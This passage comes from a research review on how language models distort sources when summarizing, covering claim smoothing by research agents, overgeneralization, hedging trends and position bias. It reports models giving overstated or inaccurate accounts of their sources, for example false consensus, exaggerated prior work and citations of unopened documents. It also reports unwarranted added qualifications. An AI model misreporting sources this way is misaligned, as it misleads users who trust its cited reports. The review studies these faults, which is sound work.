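The abstracts themselves may be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* covers 44,946 papers from four machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. Hedging words were 22.8% less common in abstracts submitted after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 than in earlier ones. At an average length of 177 words, that is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25 per 1,000 words. *SciZoom* argues that a general shift toward bolder writing would have made assertive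 words more common too, and that the pattern fits language models removing caution from authors' drafts.

Hedging fell by 31.1% at NeurIPS and by 20.7% at ICLR, the two conferences with papers from both periods, so the mix of conferences doesn't explain the drop. But the researchers did not identify which authors had used a model, and they counted ten words without checking what each one qualified. Hedging may also have been declining already. Thelwall cites a study of the journal *Science* that found hedges became less common between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

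Abstracts can be too broad as well as too confident. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimated that 52.5% of abstracts in AI evaluation research extend a finding about particular models to AI as a whole (95% CI 47.3% to 57.9%). It gives the invented but typical example of a study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". That abstract omits the same sort of detail as LLaMA's sentence on dulaglutide, but a summary that copied its claim word for word would count as faithful.

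This supports Grawitch's claim that researchers routinely generalize, but they often do so in the abstract, where he says they are most restrained. Peters and Chin-Yee also cite earlier research, some of it by Peters, showing that scientists commonly generalize beyond their evidence. Comparing a summary with its source can therefore show whether the summary changed a claim, but not whether the claim was sound.

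### How models compare with human writers

If summarizing ordinarily involves some distortion, people's summaries should show it too. In one respect they do worse than a model's. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) compared the published public summaries of 18 reviews with summaries ChatGPT-4o wrote from the reviews' abstracts. Thirteen assessors, eleven of them laypeople, rated the summaries without knowing who had written them. They considered 64% of ChatGPT's summaries good enough to submit with the review, compared with 36% of the human ones.

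Two assessors from a Cochrane editorial group also applied a checklist to the summaries. They judged that ChatGPT's summaries adequately described the limits of the evidence in 23 of 36 assessments (64%), compared with 13 of 36 (36%) for the human summaries. The 2025 study found that models tend to omit such limits, but this result shows that they don't always.

The prompt probably explains much of it. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues wrote a long prompt based on Cochrane's guidance for these summaries and revised it after early versions led ChatGPT to invent, omit or alter content. Someone who types "summarize this" doesn't get the benefit of that preparation. The researchers based the checklist on the same guidance, and two of them applied it. It recorded whether a summary described the limits of the evidence, not whether each claim kept its original scope.

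Specialists writing for clinicians and medical trainees did better. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each wrote a 200-to-300-word answer, with citations, to a clinical question. Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same ten questions using abstracts that a search system retrieved from PubMed. Without knowing which answers were human, each specialist then judged all four answers to each of five questions that other specialists had answered, making 200 assessments in total.

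The specialists' answers were the favorite in 26 of 50 comparisons. They scored significantly higher than GPT-4o's on correctness, completeness, conciseness and usefulness, but not significantly higher than Sonnet's on any of the four. The specialists averaged 9.14 out of 10 on correctness, and Sonnet averaged 9.12. The gap in usefulness was wider (8.14 to 7.34, p = 0.057), and the study could easily have missed a real difference because it used only ten questions.

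The judges' comments give Grawitch some support. Besides accuracy, they valued synthesis across sources, clinical nuance and the writer's own experience, so they wanted interpretation, but from someone who knew the field. They penalized the specialists' answers less than any model's for misinterpreting the literature. Lozano and colleagues did not record whether any answer broadened a study's conclusions, and all three models were well behind the best available by the time the paper appeared.

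*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on material ranging from fiction and news to European Union law. Three people ranked each human summary against those of five models without knowing which was which. The human summary won between 66% and 90% of the pairings, depending on the model and the collection. People rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, but rated GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 higher for coherence.

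One of the collections pairs research papers with news stories about them. When the researchers checked claims only against the paper, the human-written stories did worse than the models' average. Their scores improved when the researchers also checked outside sources, because the first check had counted true background added by journalists as error. Grawitch attributes this kind of mistake to the 2025 study. The researchers don't excuse the models in the same way, because in their account people more often add outside material to give context, while models more often make it up.

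People also depart further from a source's wording than models do. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) collected 35,626 very short summaries, mostly a single sentence, that researchers had written about papers they cited. They then had five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) summarize the abstracts of those papers. On average, 46% of the words in a researcher's summary did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for the models. New wording is therefore a normal part of summarizing. Keeping most of the old wording also does not protect a claim's scope, since changing a single word can turn a past result into a general one.

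### Newer models and other requests

Grawitch also ran a test that he calls anecdotal. He gave Peters and Chin-Yee's article to ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the study's three prompts, and the kinds of generalization that Peters and Chin-Yee had flagged did not reliably appear. The article was a poor choice for this test, because its abstract already states in the present tense that the results "indicate a strong bias in many widely used LLMs". That sentence probably counts as generalized under the study's rules, and a summary can't be rated broader than a source already in the top category.

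Better evidence that models treat claims differently depending on the user's request comes from a study of revision, not summarizing. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. When the prompt asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%. When the prompt asked only for polishing, the models added no more unsupported qualifications than the original authors had.

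Asking for scientific accuracy, without mentioning review, also made GPT-6 Astra more cautious. But in the 2025 study, forbidding inaccuracies made most models' conclusions broader. A fixed tendency to overstate would not produce both results. However, revising a paragraph doesn't require shortening it, so the experiment cannot show what GPT-6 Astra would leave out of a summary.

### A test that would decide between the two views

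The dispute continues because no one has checked the broadened claims against the evidence. Liao and colleagues did this for revisions, and their method would also work for summaries. Two PhD students read the full papers and judged 58 of the authors' claims, most of which the automatic coding had marked as retracted by GPT-6 Astra. Without knowing which model or prompt had produced each rewrite, they decided whether the paper's results supported the claim as written, supported only a weaker version, contradicted it, or did none of these because the claim explained a result. They then decided whether the rewrite's change was warranted.

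Both students found that the rewrites had changed 48 of the claims, and they agreed that 28 of those changes were warranted and 10 unnecessary. Changes were always warranted when both students considered the claim overstated or contradicted, and always unnecessary when both considered it supported. Counting altered wording would not have separated the warranted changes from the unnecessary ones.

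For summaries, specialists would judge whether the full paper supports the broader version of each claim that a summary had broadened. They should also judge claims from human summaries of the same papers, without knowing who or what wrote each summary, and some claims that the summaries had not broadened, to show how strict the judges are. They should record separately whether other research supports each claim, since a statement about dulaglutide might be true because of trials that the summarized paper never mentions. Using a language model in place of the specialists would be risky. When Liao and colleagues had one judge claims from a sheet of each paper's results, two other students who checked a sample disagreed with all 12 of the model's "overstated" labels.

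If the specialists accepted most of the broadened claims, Grawitch would be right that the 2025 study mainly measured style. If they rejected many, and rejected the models' claims more often than the human writers', Peters and Chin-Yee's interpretation would stand. Their judgments could easily differ by type of change. They would very likely accept the bariatric surgery sentence, but they would reject the diabetes sentence unless the study had done more than observe an association.

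## Whether research agents of 2026 still overstate their sources

The 2025 experiment gave each model one paper at a time. A research agent is a language model that searches for documents and writes a cited report from them. It has to decide what ten or thirty documents establish together, which gives it more chances to overstate. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven agents on 125 research questions. Depending on the agent, 26% to 91% of the main conclusions scored as materially stronger or broader than the cited documents justified.

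### What counts as claim smoothing

Singha Roy and colleagues call a claim "smoothed" when it combines several pieces of evidence into a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants, even though some of the evidence supports at least part of it. Because of that partial support, the claim can pass an ordinary citation check, which stops once it finds a source that backs the claim.

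In one example, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, was asked which of two ways of building models for both images and text looked more promising. One turns a picture into a string of tokens that the model predicts one after another, like words. The other builds on Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from random noise and refines it into a picture. Luna's answer was that tokens appeared more promising.

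The scoring works as follows:

1. A model (GPT-5-mini) copies out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight of them, with any hedges and conditions attached.
2. For each conclusion, the same model goes through every document the report cites, once looking for support and once for anything that contradicts or limits the conclusion. In the paper on Emu3, a token-based model, it found that Emu3 had beaten a version of Stable Diffusion when people judged the results. In the same paper it found a table in which Emu3 scored lower than that version on a benchmark called GenEval.
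3. The model groups the evidence by aspect, so that findings on the same point sit side by side. Both Emu3 results went under the performance and efficiency of the two approaches. Another aspect was how well tokens suit the way developers train language models.
4. GPT-5 reads the conclusion and the grouped evidence, and decides how much the conclusion would have to change to be faithful.

| Score | Change needed |
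|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat |
| 3 | Keep the direction, but change the scope, comparison or confidence |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially, or make it mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Luna's claim scored 4. Several of the cited studies found that diffusion models, or hybrids of the two approaches, scaled better and used computing power more efficiently. The documents supported calling tokens a workable and fast-improving approach, but not calling any approach the best.

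### Results for the seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe. They drew their questions from four existing collections, and the table pools the results. DR Tulu and QUEST are research agents that anyone can download, and Gemini Deep Research is Google's commercial agent. The other four systems are general models with web search.

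| System | Conclusions | Mean score | 3 or more | 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 814 | 1.9 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 824 | 1.9 | 28% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 839 | 2.3 | 50% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 819 | 2.5 | 56% | 6% |
| QUEST | 759 | 2.6 | 61% | 16% |
| DR Tulu | 777 | 2.6 | 63% | 9% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 842 | 3.2 | 91% | 33% |

Severe smoothing was about twelve times as common in Gemini Deep Research's reports as in those of the two GPT-5.6 models. The Claude models smoothed about twice as many conclusions as the GPT-5.6 models, but mostly at level 3, where the direction of the claim is unchanged.

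Gemini Deep Research also wrote the longest reports and cited the most documents, averaging 31 to 49 per report. This could have worsened its score, because the scorer looks for counter-evidence in every cited document. Systems that cited more did tend to score worse. Within any one system's reports, however, the number of citations made almost no difference, and QUEST smoothed most of its conclusions while citing only about ten documents per report. The number of citations therefore probably doesn't explain the gap.

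### Patterns in the smoothed claims

Singha Roy and colleagues describe three patterns that recur across the systems.

| Pattern | Claim in the report | What the documents supported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported composition: separate findings joined into a stronger one | Combining satellite positioning with motion sensors and laser mapping protects a car even from a perfectly faked satellite signal (score 4) | The combination often detects or limits such attacks, but it has known failures and delays |
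| Scope expansion: a result stated without its conditions | Models trained by reward cope with new situations, while models trained on worked examples tend to memorize (score 4) | Training on examples sometimes works as well or better, and training by reward depends on the reward, the starting model and the computing power |
| Premature closure: conclusive wording for an open matter | A method of joint training "fundamentally resolves" the problem of institutions holding different kinds of data, while "strictly preserving" privacy (score 5) | The method reduces both problems, but performance still falls as the data differ more, and privacy attacks remain possible |

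Scope expansion is overgeneralization and premature closure is increased certainty, so both could appear in a summary of a single paper. Composition is more typical of reports that draw on many sources. It is also the hardest of the three for a reader to catch, because each part of the claim may have a sound citation even though the combination has none.

The wording of the question seems to matter too. When a user asks which of two approaches is more promising and why, the question assumes that one is, and an agent justifying its choice tends to drop the qualifications that weaken it. Luna's claim about image tokens answered a question of this kind. Requests for an overview of a topic also produced severe cases, in which an agent applied one finding to the whole topic. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed both tendencies while reading the smoothed claims but did not count how often each kind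 of question led to smoothing, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### How far to trust the scores

Two of the researchers scored 73 of the claims using the same instructions as GPT-5, without knowing which system had written each claim. They gave the same score 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 matched one of them, the main annotator, almost as closely (56% and 93%). But that annotator confirmed only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 had flagged for material smoothing (a score of 3 or above), so more than a third of these flags are open to dispute.

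The 73 claims came from Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini Deep Research. The annotator ranked the three systems in the same order as GPT-5 but saw a smaller gap between them. Gemini Deep Research averaged 0.75 points above Luna in the annotator's scores and 1.33 points above it in GPT-5's. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also produced the same order as judges, but they were much harsher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Luna an average of 2.88, compared with 1.71 from GPT-5. The order looks reliable, but the percentages depend on the judge. None of the 73 claims came from a Claude model, so the finding that Claude smooths more than GPT-5.6 rests entirely on an OpenAI model's scores.

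The deliberate search for counter-evidence could also inflate the scores, since a large literature contains exceptions to almost any claim. To guard against this, the judge is instructed not to count the items on each side. One report predicted that reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards would become a mainstream part of training reasoning models. The search found 77 items against this claim and 61 for it, but the claim scored only 2, because most of the objections were about where the method works, not whether developers would adopt it.

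The instructions also limit the judge to the collected evidence, so agreement between people and GPT-5 cannot show whether the collection was fair. In a separate, somewhat reassuring test, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their reports using the collected evidence, then graded the results against checklists that experts had written for another purpose. Luna's grade rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet 5's by 12.0, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 points when they revised without new material. The evidence apparently contained material that experts wanted in a good report.

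The score penalizes overstatement but not excessive caution, so a report that hedged everything could do very well. This may have helped the GPT-5.6 models. When Liao and colleagues asked for revisions that would survive peer review, GPT-5.6 Sol added qualifications with no basis in the text to roughly half of the paragraphs analyzing results, while the Claude models added almost none. But GPT-5.6 Sol added few when it wrote new paragraphs from a list of results, which is closer to what a research agent does, so habitual hedging explains its low scores only partly at most.

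### Agents seldom open the documents they cite

On the 65 questions in the largest collection, Luna and Sonnet 5 did not open most of the documents they cited, so they could not pass on qualifications that appeared only in the full text of those documents. Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). In about two-thirds of their reports, the models opened none of the pages they cited. Luna worked mostly from search snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters, or roughly 100 words. A snippet may contain a paper's headline result, but it is unlikely to include the section on limitations.

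Sonnet 5 may have seen more text than the 2% figure suggests. Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so Singha Roy and colleagues could count only the pages that the model fetched in full.

Agents can open a source and still report it carelessly. QUEST visited 74% of the documents it cited on these questions, yet 55% of its conclusions were materially smoothed. When QUEST visits a page, a different model reads it and returns an extract chosen to match what QUEST was looking for, so qualifications can disappear before QUEST starts writing. Extra rounds of rewriting can add to the problem. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase each radiology sentence repeatedly, and one version of Claude 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five. Repetition mattered less for research findings, where most of the change came in the first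 round.

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested only one small model. It varied how much of each source the model saw and found that this limited how many of the model's cited claims the sources supported. Even in the best setting, about 42% of the claims lacked support.

### Full documents and better instructions

To test whether reading the full sources would help, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 of the questions again. In some runs, they turned off web search and gave the model the full text of every document its original report had cited. In some, they added instructions to state the setting of each result, point out disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger claim, and use conclusive language only where the sources warranted it. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially smoothed.

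| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, original prompt | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with the instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents, original prompt | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with the instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each change helped a little by itself, and the two together cut material smoothing by more than half. If their separate effects had added up, Luna's share would have fallen to about 20% and Sonnet 5's to about 34%. The actual drop was probably larger because a model told to state the conditions of a result can't do so if the snippet leaves them out, and a model given the whole paper has no instruction in the original prompt to include those conditions in its conclusions.

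For example, one question was how a model can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. A report written from web search advised that protection for old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although its sources included evidence that freezing parts of a model works. That claim scored 4. The new report, written with the documents and the instructions, listed freezing and softer constraints as alternatives, and the claim scored 1.

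The improved reports were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals and contained about a tenth fewer conclusions, so the models did not improve by writing less. But the instructions listed almost exactly the faults that the score measures. The experiment shows that these models can avoid particular faults when a prompt lists them and the evidence is available. It doesn't show that a general request for care would work, and in the 2025 study a prompt forbidding inaccuracies made most models' conclusions broader. The researchers also didn't test an agent that finds and reads whole documents on its own.

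### Other audits of overstatement

Two other studies from 2026 also gave models the documents and told them to be careful, with less success.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a report makes a claim that its sources dispute. The method splits the report into single claims and labels each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The main score is the share of claims in conflict, so a report with four such claims out of six scores 0.67. A second score measures how strongly a claim is opposed by dividing the number of documents that contradict it by the number that either support or contradict it. A claim with three documents for it and one against scores 0.25. The labeling correctly identified whether a conflict existed in 93% of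 2,293 test cases.

Liu and colleagues then had three smaller models write three-paragraph reports on 100 contested subjects, using passages that disagreed. About half of the claims conflicted.

| Model | Plain prompt | Told to hedge and consider all sides | Given detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 52% | 56% |

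The detailed rules resembled the instructions in the smoothing experiment, yet they barely changed the score. This may be partly because the models were weaker, but the measure is probably another reason. If a report states that one study found a benefit and another found none, the method may extract two claims, each contradicted by at least one document. A fair account of a dispute would then score as badly as a one-sided one. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation.

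The second score also makes the result less alarming. It averaged 0.15 for GPT-5.4 Mini with the plain prompt, and half of the claims were in conflict, so on average at most about 28% of the documents taking a side on a disputed claim opposed it. The models mostly stated the majority view of their sources and left out the minority. Whether that is a distortion depends on how good the dissenting documents are, but the method treats all documents as equally reliable. Singha Roy and colleagues point out that it can also miss smoothing altogether, because every document may support a claim that still omits an important condition.

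The other study used human judges. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. They gave all the articles to Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Google's NotebookLM, and asked each tool to review the literature on ten themes. The prompt forbade calling anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated one.

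Two experts assessed the reviews without knowing which tool had written which. They found the reviews largely accurate, with average accuracy marks between 3.6 and 4.3 out of 5. But on the theme of where the literature agrees, all three reviews were more confident than the articles justified, and NotebookLM's review described an "absolute consensus". Asking where the literature agrees presupposes that it does, just as asking which approach is more promising presupposes that one is. This evidence comes from the experts' written comments on three reviews, so it can't show how often the tools overstate, but full documents and an explicit ban were not enough to prevent overstatement here.

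The tools also exaggerated how much had been written about the subject. Of the 102 articles, 84 mention the Spanish plume only in passing. When Al Kalbani and colleagues asked the tools to classify the articles, Codex labeled 79% of these passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. Every quotation that Codex and Claude Code supplied in that task appeared word for word in its source article, so checking the quotations' accuracy would not have revealed the mislabeling.

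Plain errors are also common, but they are different from overstatement. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared models' conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews and found that 45% to 84% of the models' conclusions, depending on the system, contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. A contradiction can either understate or overstate a finding, so these figures don't show in which direction the models distort.

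### Models released since

OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models than the ones Singha Roy and colleagues tested, and no published study appears to have scored these newer models for smoothing. Two studies of related behavior found errors in opposite directions.

Liao and colleagues gave 12 models a sheet listing a paper's methods and results, including the unfavorable ones, and asked them to write paragraphs from it. Every discussion paragraph GPT-6 Astra wrote contained at least one qualification that had no basis in the sheet, although the prompt did not mention peer review. Most other models rarely added such qualifications. The sheet covered only one paper's results, so the task did not test whether GPT-6 Astra combines findings from different sources too freely.

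*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested that model and five others from OpenAI and Anthropic on a task closer to writing a research report. The models had to search the literature and report whether anyone had already studied a given question. The main set of 40 questions came from papers that a 2026 conference had just accepted. The search excluded those papers, so the correct answer was that the questions were still open.

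The answers often exaggerated what earlier papers had done. One question asked whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they would share in a conversation. GPT-6 Sol replied that this had been studied "substantially", citing a paper that had tested different privacy settings and used far more of each user's history. Across the 40 questions, the models said 43 times that a cited paper answered the question or differed from it in only one important respect. GPT-6 Astra, grading without seeing the answers, judged 34 of those descriptions wrong. The models that had written the answers also rejected 31 of the 34 when they checked the papers separately.

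These answers sound cautious because they raise the possibility that a researcher's idea is not new, but they do so by overstating the sources. A hedged tone therefore doesn't show that a report has described its documents correctly.

More capable models did not do better. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the questions to be open, but it clearly said so in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models given the same papers, the gap between these two percentages tended to be larger for more capable models, with a correlation of 0.81. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic, because a weaker model that wrongly judges some open questions to be studied has a lower first percentage, which leaves less room for a gap. Language models also did the labeling and grading, and most of the questions concerned machine learning.

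Zyskind tested two remedies on all six models, using the same papers for each. Telling a model to begin with its own yes-or-no judgment raised the share of clear answers only from 52% to 63%, because the model's later descriptions of earlier papers still made the question sound partly answered. Filling in a fixed template with the model's judgment and its separate checks of the cited papers raised the share to 92%.

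## Whether a passage's position decides how much weight it gets

When a model summarizes several documents, the user may have pasted them in at random, or a search engine may have ranked them. If the model gives more weight to whatever comes first, reordering the same documents will change the summary's emphasis, and someone who reads only the summary can't tell. Experiments have found position effects in many models, though not always in the same direction. Most of the evidence comes from models from 2023 and 2024. Newer models find facts almost equally well wherever they appear, but researchers have hardly tested whether position still affects how much weight these models give each document in a summary.

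### Why overlap with the opening does not prove bias

News writers usually put the main facts in the first few paragraphs, so a good summary of a news story draws heavily on its opening. The primacy score of Alessa and colleagues, which compares a summary with the first and middle thirds of its source, therefore can't show whether a model favored the opening because of its position or its content.

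In *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024) matched each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the article, divided the article into ten segments, and counted how many summary sentences came from each. They considered a model biased only if its counts differed from those for human summaries of the same articles. By this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo showed little bias on three of four collections. On the fourth, XSum, where summaries are only one or two sentences long, human summaries drew on the whole article, but the models' summaries drew mostly on the beginning.

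Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, found a wider gap. They traced the two-word sequences in each summary back to their positions in the source, using six models and ten collections of texts. In 51 of 55 combinations of model and collection, these positions differed significantly between the models' summaries and the human ones, and the models generally took more from the first fifth of the text. Some of the longer documents didn't fit in the models' context windows, so the models never received the end. But the gap also appeared in collections of short texts that did fit.

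Even a difference from human summaries doesn't prove that position is the cause. Models might give more weight to a kind of content, such as background, that happens to come early.

### How reordering isolates position

To separate the effect of position from that of content, researchers give a model the same documents in different orders. Three articles have six possible orders, and each article comes first in two of them, second in two and third in two. Suppose one article gets five of a summary's ten sentences when it comes first, but three when it comes second or third. The article is the same each time, so its content can't explain the difference.

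Four documents can be arranged in 24 orders, and five in 120. Rotating four documents requires only four orders (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) and puts each document in each position once. But B follows A in three of the four orders, so an effect of B's position is hard to separate from an effect of coming after A.

Reordering a source tests the effect of position best when the original order is arbitrary. Shuffling the sections of a research paper breaks its argument, and that alone might change a model's summary.

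### From lead bias to "lost in the middle"

Researchers studied "lead bias", a preference for the opening of an article, in earlier summarization systems. According to Chhabra and colleagues, some tried to remove it and others used it to improve news summaries.

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) showed that the end of the input can have an advantage too. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that passage appeared. The models did best when it came first or last and worse when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points. With 20 or 30 passages, its worst result was below the 56.1% it scored with no passages.

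One innocent explanation is that the models treated the passages as search results, which normally come in order of relevance. Liu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the other passages and telling the models that the order was random, but the trends stayed the same.

Answering a question means finding one fact, while a summary must divide its space among many. Ravaut and colleagues ran a test closer to summarizing. They placed one relevant document among four or six irrelevant ones, labeled each, and asked for a summary of only the relevant one. Quality dropped noticeably when that document was in the middle. Mistral-7B did better when it was at the beginning, Flan-UL2 when it was at the end, and GPT-3.5 when it was at either. This was still partly a search task, because the model had to ignore the other documents.

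In another experiment, they gave the models only the first and last documents of each set. The models kept 91% to 100% of the scores they had received with all five or seven documents. This fits the researchers' conclusion that models largely ignore the middle, but news articles on the same event repeat one another, so a summary of two articles could match the human summary almost as well as a summary of five.

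Position can also affect whose views a summary includes. In *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, Olabisi and Agrawal (2024) grouped social media posts by dialect before summarizing them. Three of seven systems then relied up to three times as heavily on the posts at the beginning, which favored the group that came first. The effect was weak in GPT-3.5, the most advanced of the seven.

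### Are summaries less accurate about the middle?

Wan and colleagues examined six collections, ranging from sets of five research abstracts (about 800 words) to sets of 100 documents (about 88,000 words). Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, summarized the five smaller collections. For the largest, SummHay, the researchers used existing summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used a smaller model, MiniCheck, to score how well each document supported each summary sentence, then credited the sentence to the document that supported it best.

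On four of the collections, faithfulness was generally highest for the first and last documents and lowest for those in between. The other two fit this pattern less well. On DiverseSumm, which has ten articles about one news event, the trend was closer to a straight line. On SummHay, GPT-4o and Claude Opus were less faithful to the middle, but Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to it.

These scores measure faithfulness, not emphasis, but a separate analysis of coverage found a similar pattern. Summaries drew more on the beginning of the source, or on both its beginning and end.

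These results compare different documents in different positions, so Wan and colleagues also ran a reordering test with GPT-4o. They ranked the documents in each set by similarity to a human summary and put the most important ones at the start, in the middle or at the end. The table shows the average faithfulness scores out of 100.

| Collection | Original order | Important first | Important in the middle | Important last |
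|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The researchers conclude that models are less faithful when the important documents are in the middle, but only two of the five collections clearly support this. On the two collections of papers, scores were highest with the important documents in the middle, by about a point. The researchers point out that the middle arrangement changed scores the most on average, but this average counts improvements as well as losses.

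Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The original order of MultiNews and MultiXScience was random, so if position were all that mattered, it should have scored between the other three arrangements, but it scored higher than all of them. The 22-point advantage of the end over the beginning on SummHay is much less likely to be noise.

SummHay also has by far the longest inputs, and length seems to affect which position does best. Wan and colleagues had models summarize one document, then two, and so on. On the ArXiv and PubMed papers, faithfulness fell as the input grew, then rose past a certain length. The researchers suggest that the models start to focus on the later documents at that point. If so, a model that favors the first of three short articles might favor the last of 100 long ones.

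### Remedies and their limits

Wan and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, telling GPT-4o to pay special attention to the documents at the top, middle or bottom. This helped somewhat, but not always for the position they named. On PubMed papers, telling it to focus on the top produced the most faithful sentences about the middle.

They also tried three methods that change the process:

- summarizing each document separately and merging the summaries
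- updating one running summary as each new document arrives
- summarizing the documents in every possible order and combining the results

All three methods produced less faithful summaries than the ordinary prompt on every collection. The running summary tended to keep content from the first document or switch to content from the last. Combining summaries made from every document order should cancel out any preference for a position, but a model does the combining and can introduce new errors.

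Ravaut and colleagues had more success with the first two methods on older models. They built a test set of 225 documents whose important content starts at least 1,200 words in. Both methods significantly improved Mistral-7B's summaries. The methods worked well on scientific papers, which divide naturally into sections, but seemed to worsen summaries of other kinds of documents.

These effects are also hard to measure because GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge of faithfulness depends on the order of the documents. Wan and colleagues found this in all five collections they tested, though no single position was consistently worst. Such a judge could give the same summary a lower score just because the evidence was in a different place. They recommend checking each summary sentence against one document at a time and keeping the highest score. This was nearly as accurate as giving GPT-4o all the documents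 together (63.3% versus 64.1%), and the order of the documents can't affect it.

### Three articles in six orders

Ma tested emphasis more directly than most earlier studies did, because the model had to represent three articles fairly at once. She collected 120 articles about abortion from six American news sources and labeled each as supporting abortion rights, opposing them or neutral. She then grouped the articles into 40 sets, each containing one article of each kind, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each set in all six possible orders, for a total of 240 summaries.

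Whatever its stance, an article was closer to the summary by BERTScore when it came first:

| Article's stance | First minus second | First minus third | Variation explained by position (eta squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports abortion rights | 0.038 | 0.028 | 7.2% |
| Neutral | 0.027 | 0.028 | 7.1% |
| Opposes abortion rights | 0.024 | 0.021 | 3.8% |

Only the first article had an advantage, since the second and third positions did not differ significantly. Position accounted for 4% to 7% of the variation in the scores, as measured by eta squared. The rest came from other things, including differences between the articles.

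It's hard to say what these numbers mean for a reader. A BERTScore difference of 0.03 could reflect an extra sentence about the first article, or just a few words closer to its vocabulary. Ma suggests that the model adopts the first article's wording and line of argument, but she did not test this. ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, and SummaC, which measures entailment, showed no significant effect, although ROUGE-L came close for articles supporting abortion rights (p = 0.055). Neither measure is very sensitive when a 200-word summary paraphrases a much longer article, so these results don't rule out a change in emphasis.

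BERTScore may have a weakness here too, because the model behind it can process only 512 tokens at a time and many of the articles were longer. Ma describes splitting the articles for SummaC but not for BERTScore. If the software cut them off, the scores mostly compare each summary with the articles' opening paragraphs. That wouldn't create a preference for the first article, but the scores would miss much of what the articles contain.

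The 240 summaries also come from only 40 sets of articles, but the reported statistics treat them as independent. This could make the evidence look weaker or stronger than it is. Each article appeared equally often in each position, so differences between articles cancel out in the averages, but they still add noise that makes an effect harder to detect. However, if a few sets showed a large effect and the rest showed none, counting each set six times would exaggerate how certain the result is. A better analysis would calculate one difference per set (the score when first minus the average score when later) and test those 40 differences.

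The results for the three stances aren't independent confirmations either, because they come from the same summaries, where more space for one article leaves less for the others. The experiment is good evidence that order affected this model's summaries of these articles, but with one model, one subject and one prompt, it can't show how general the effect is.

### Why position might matter inside a model

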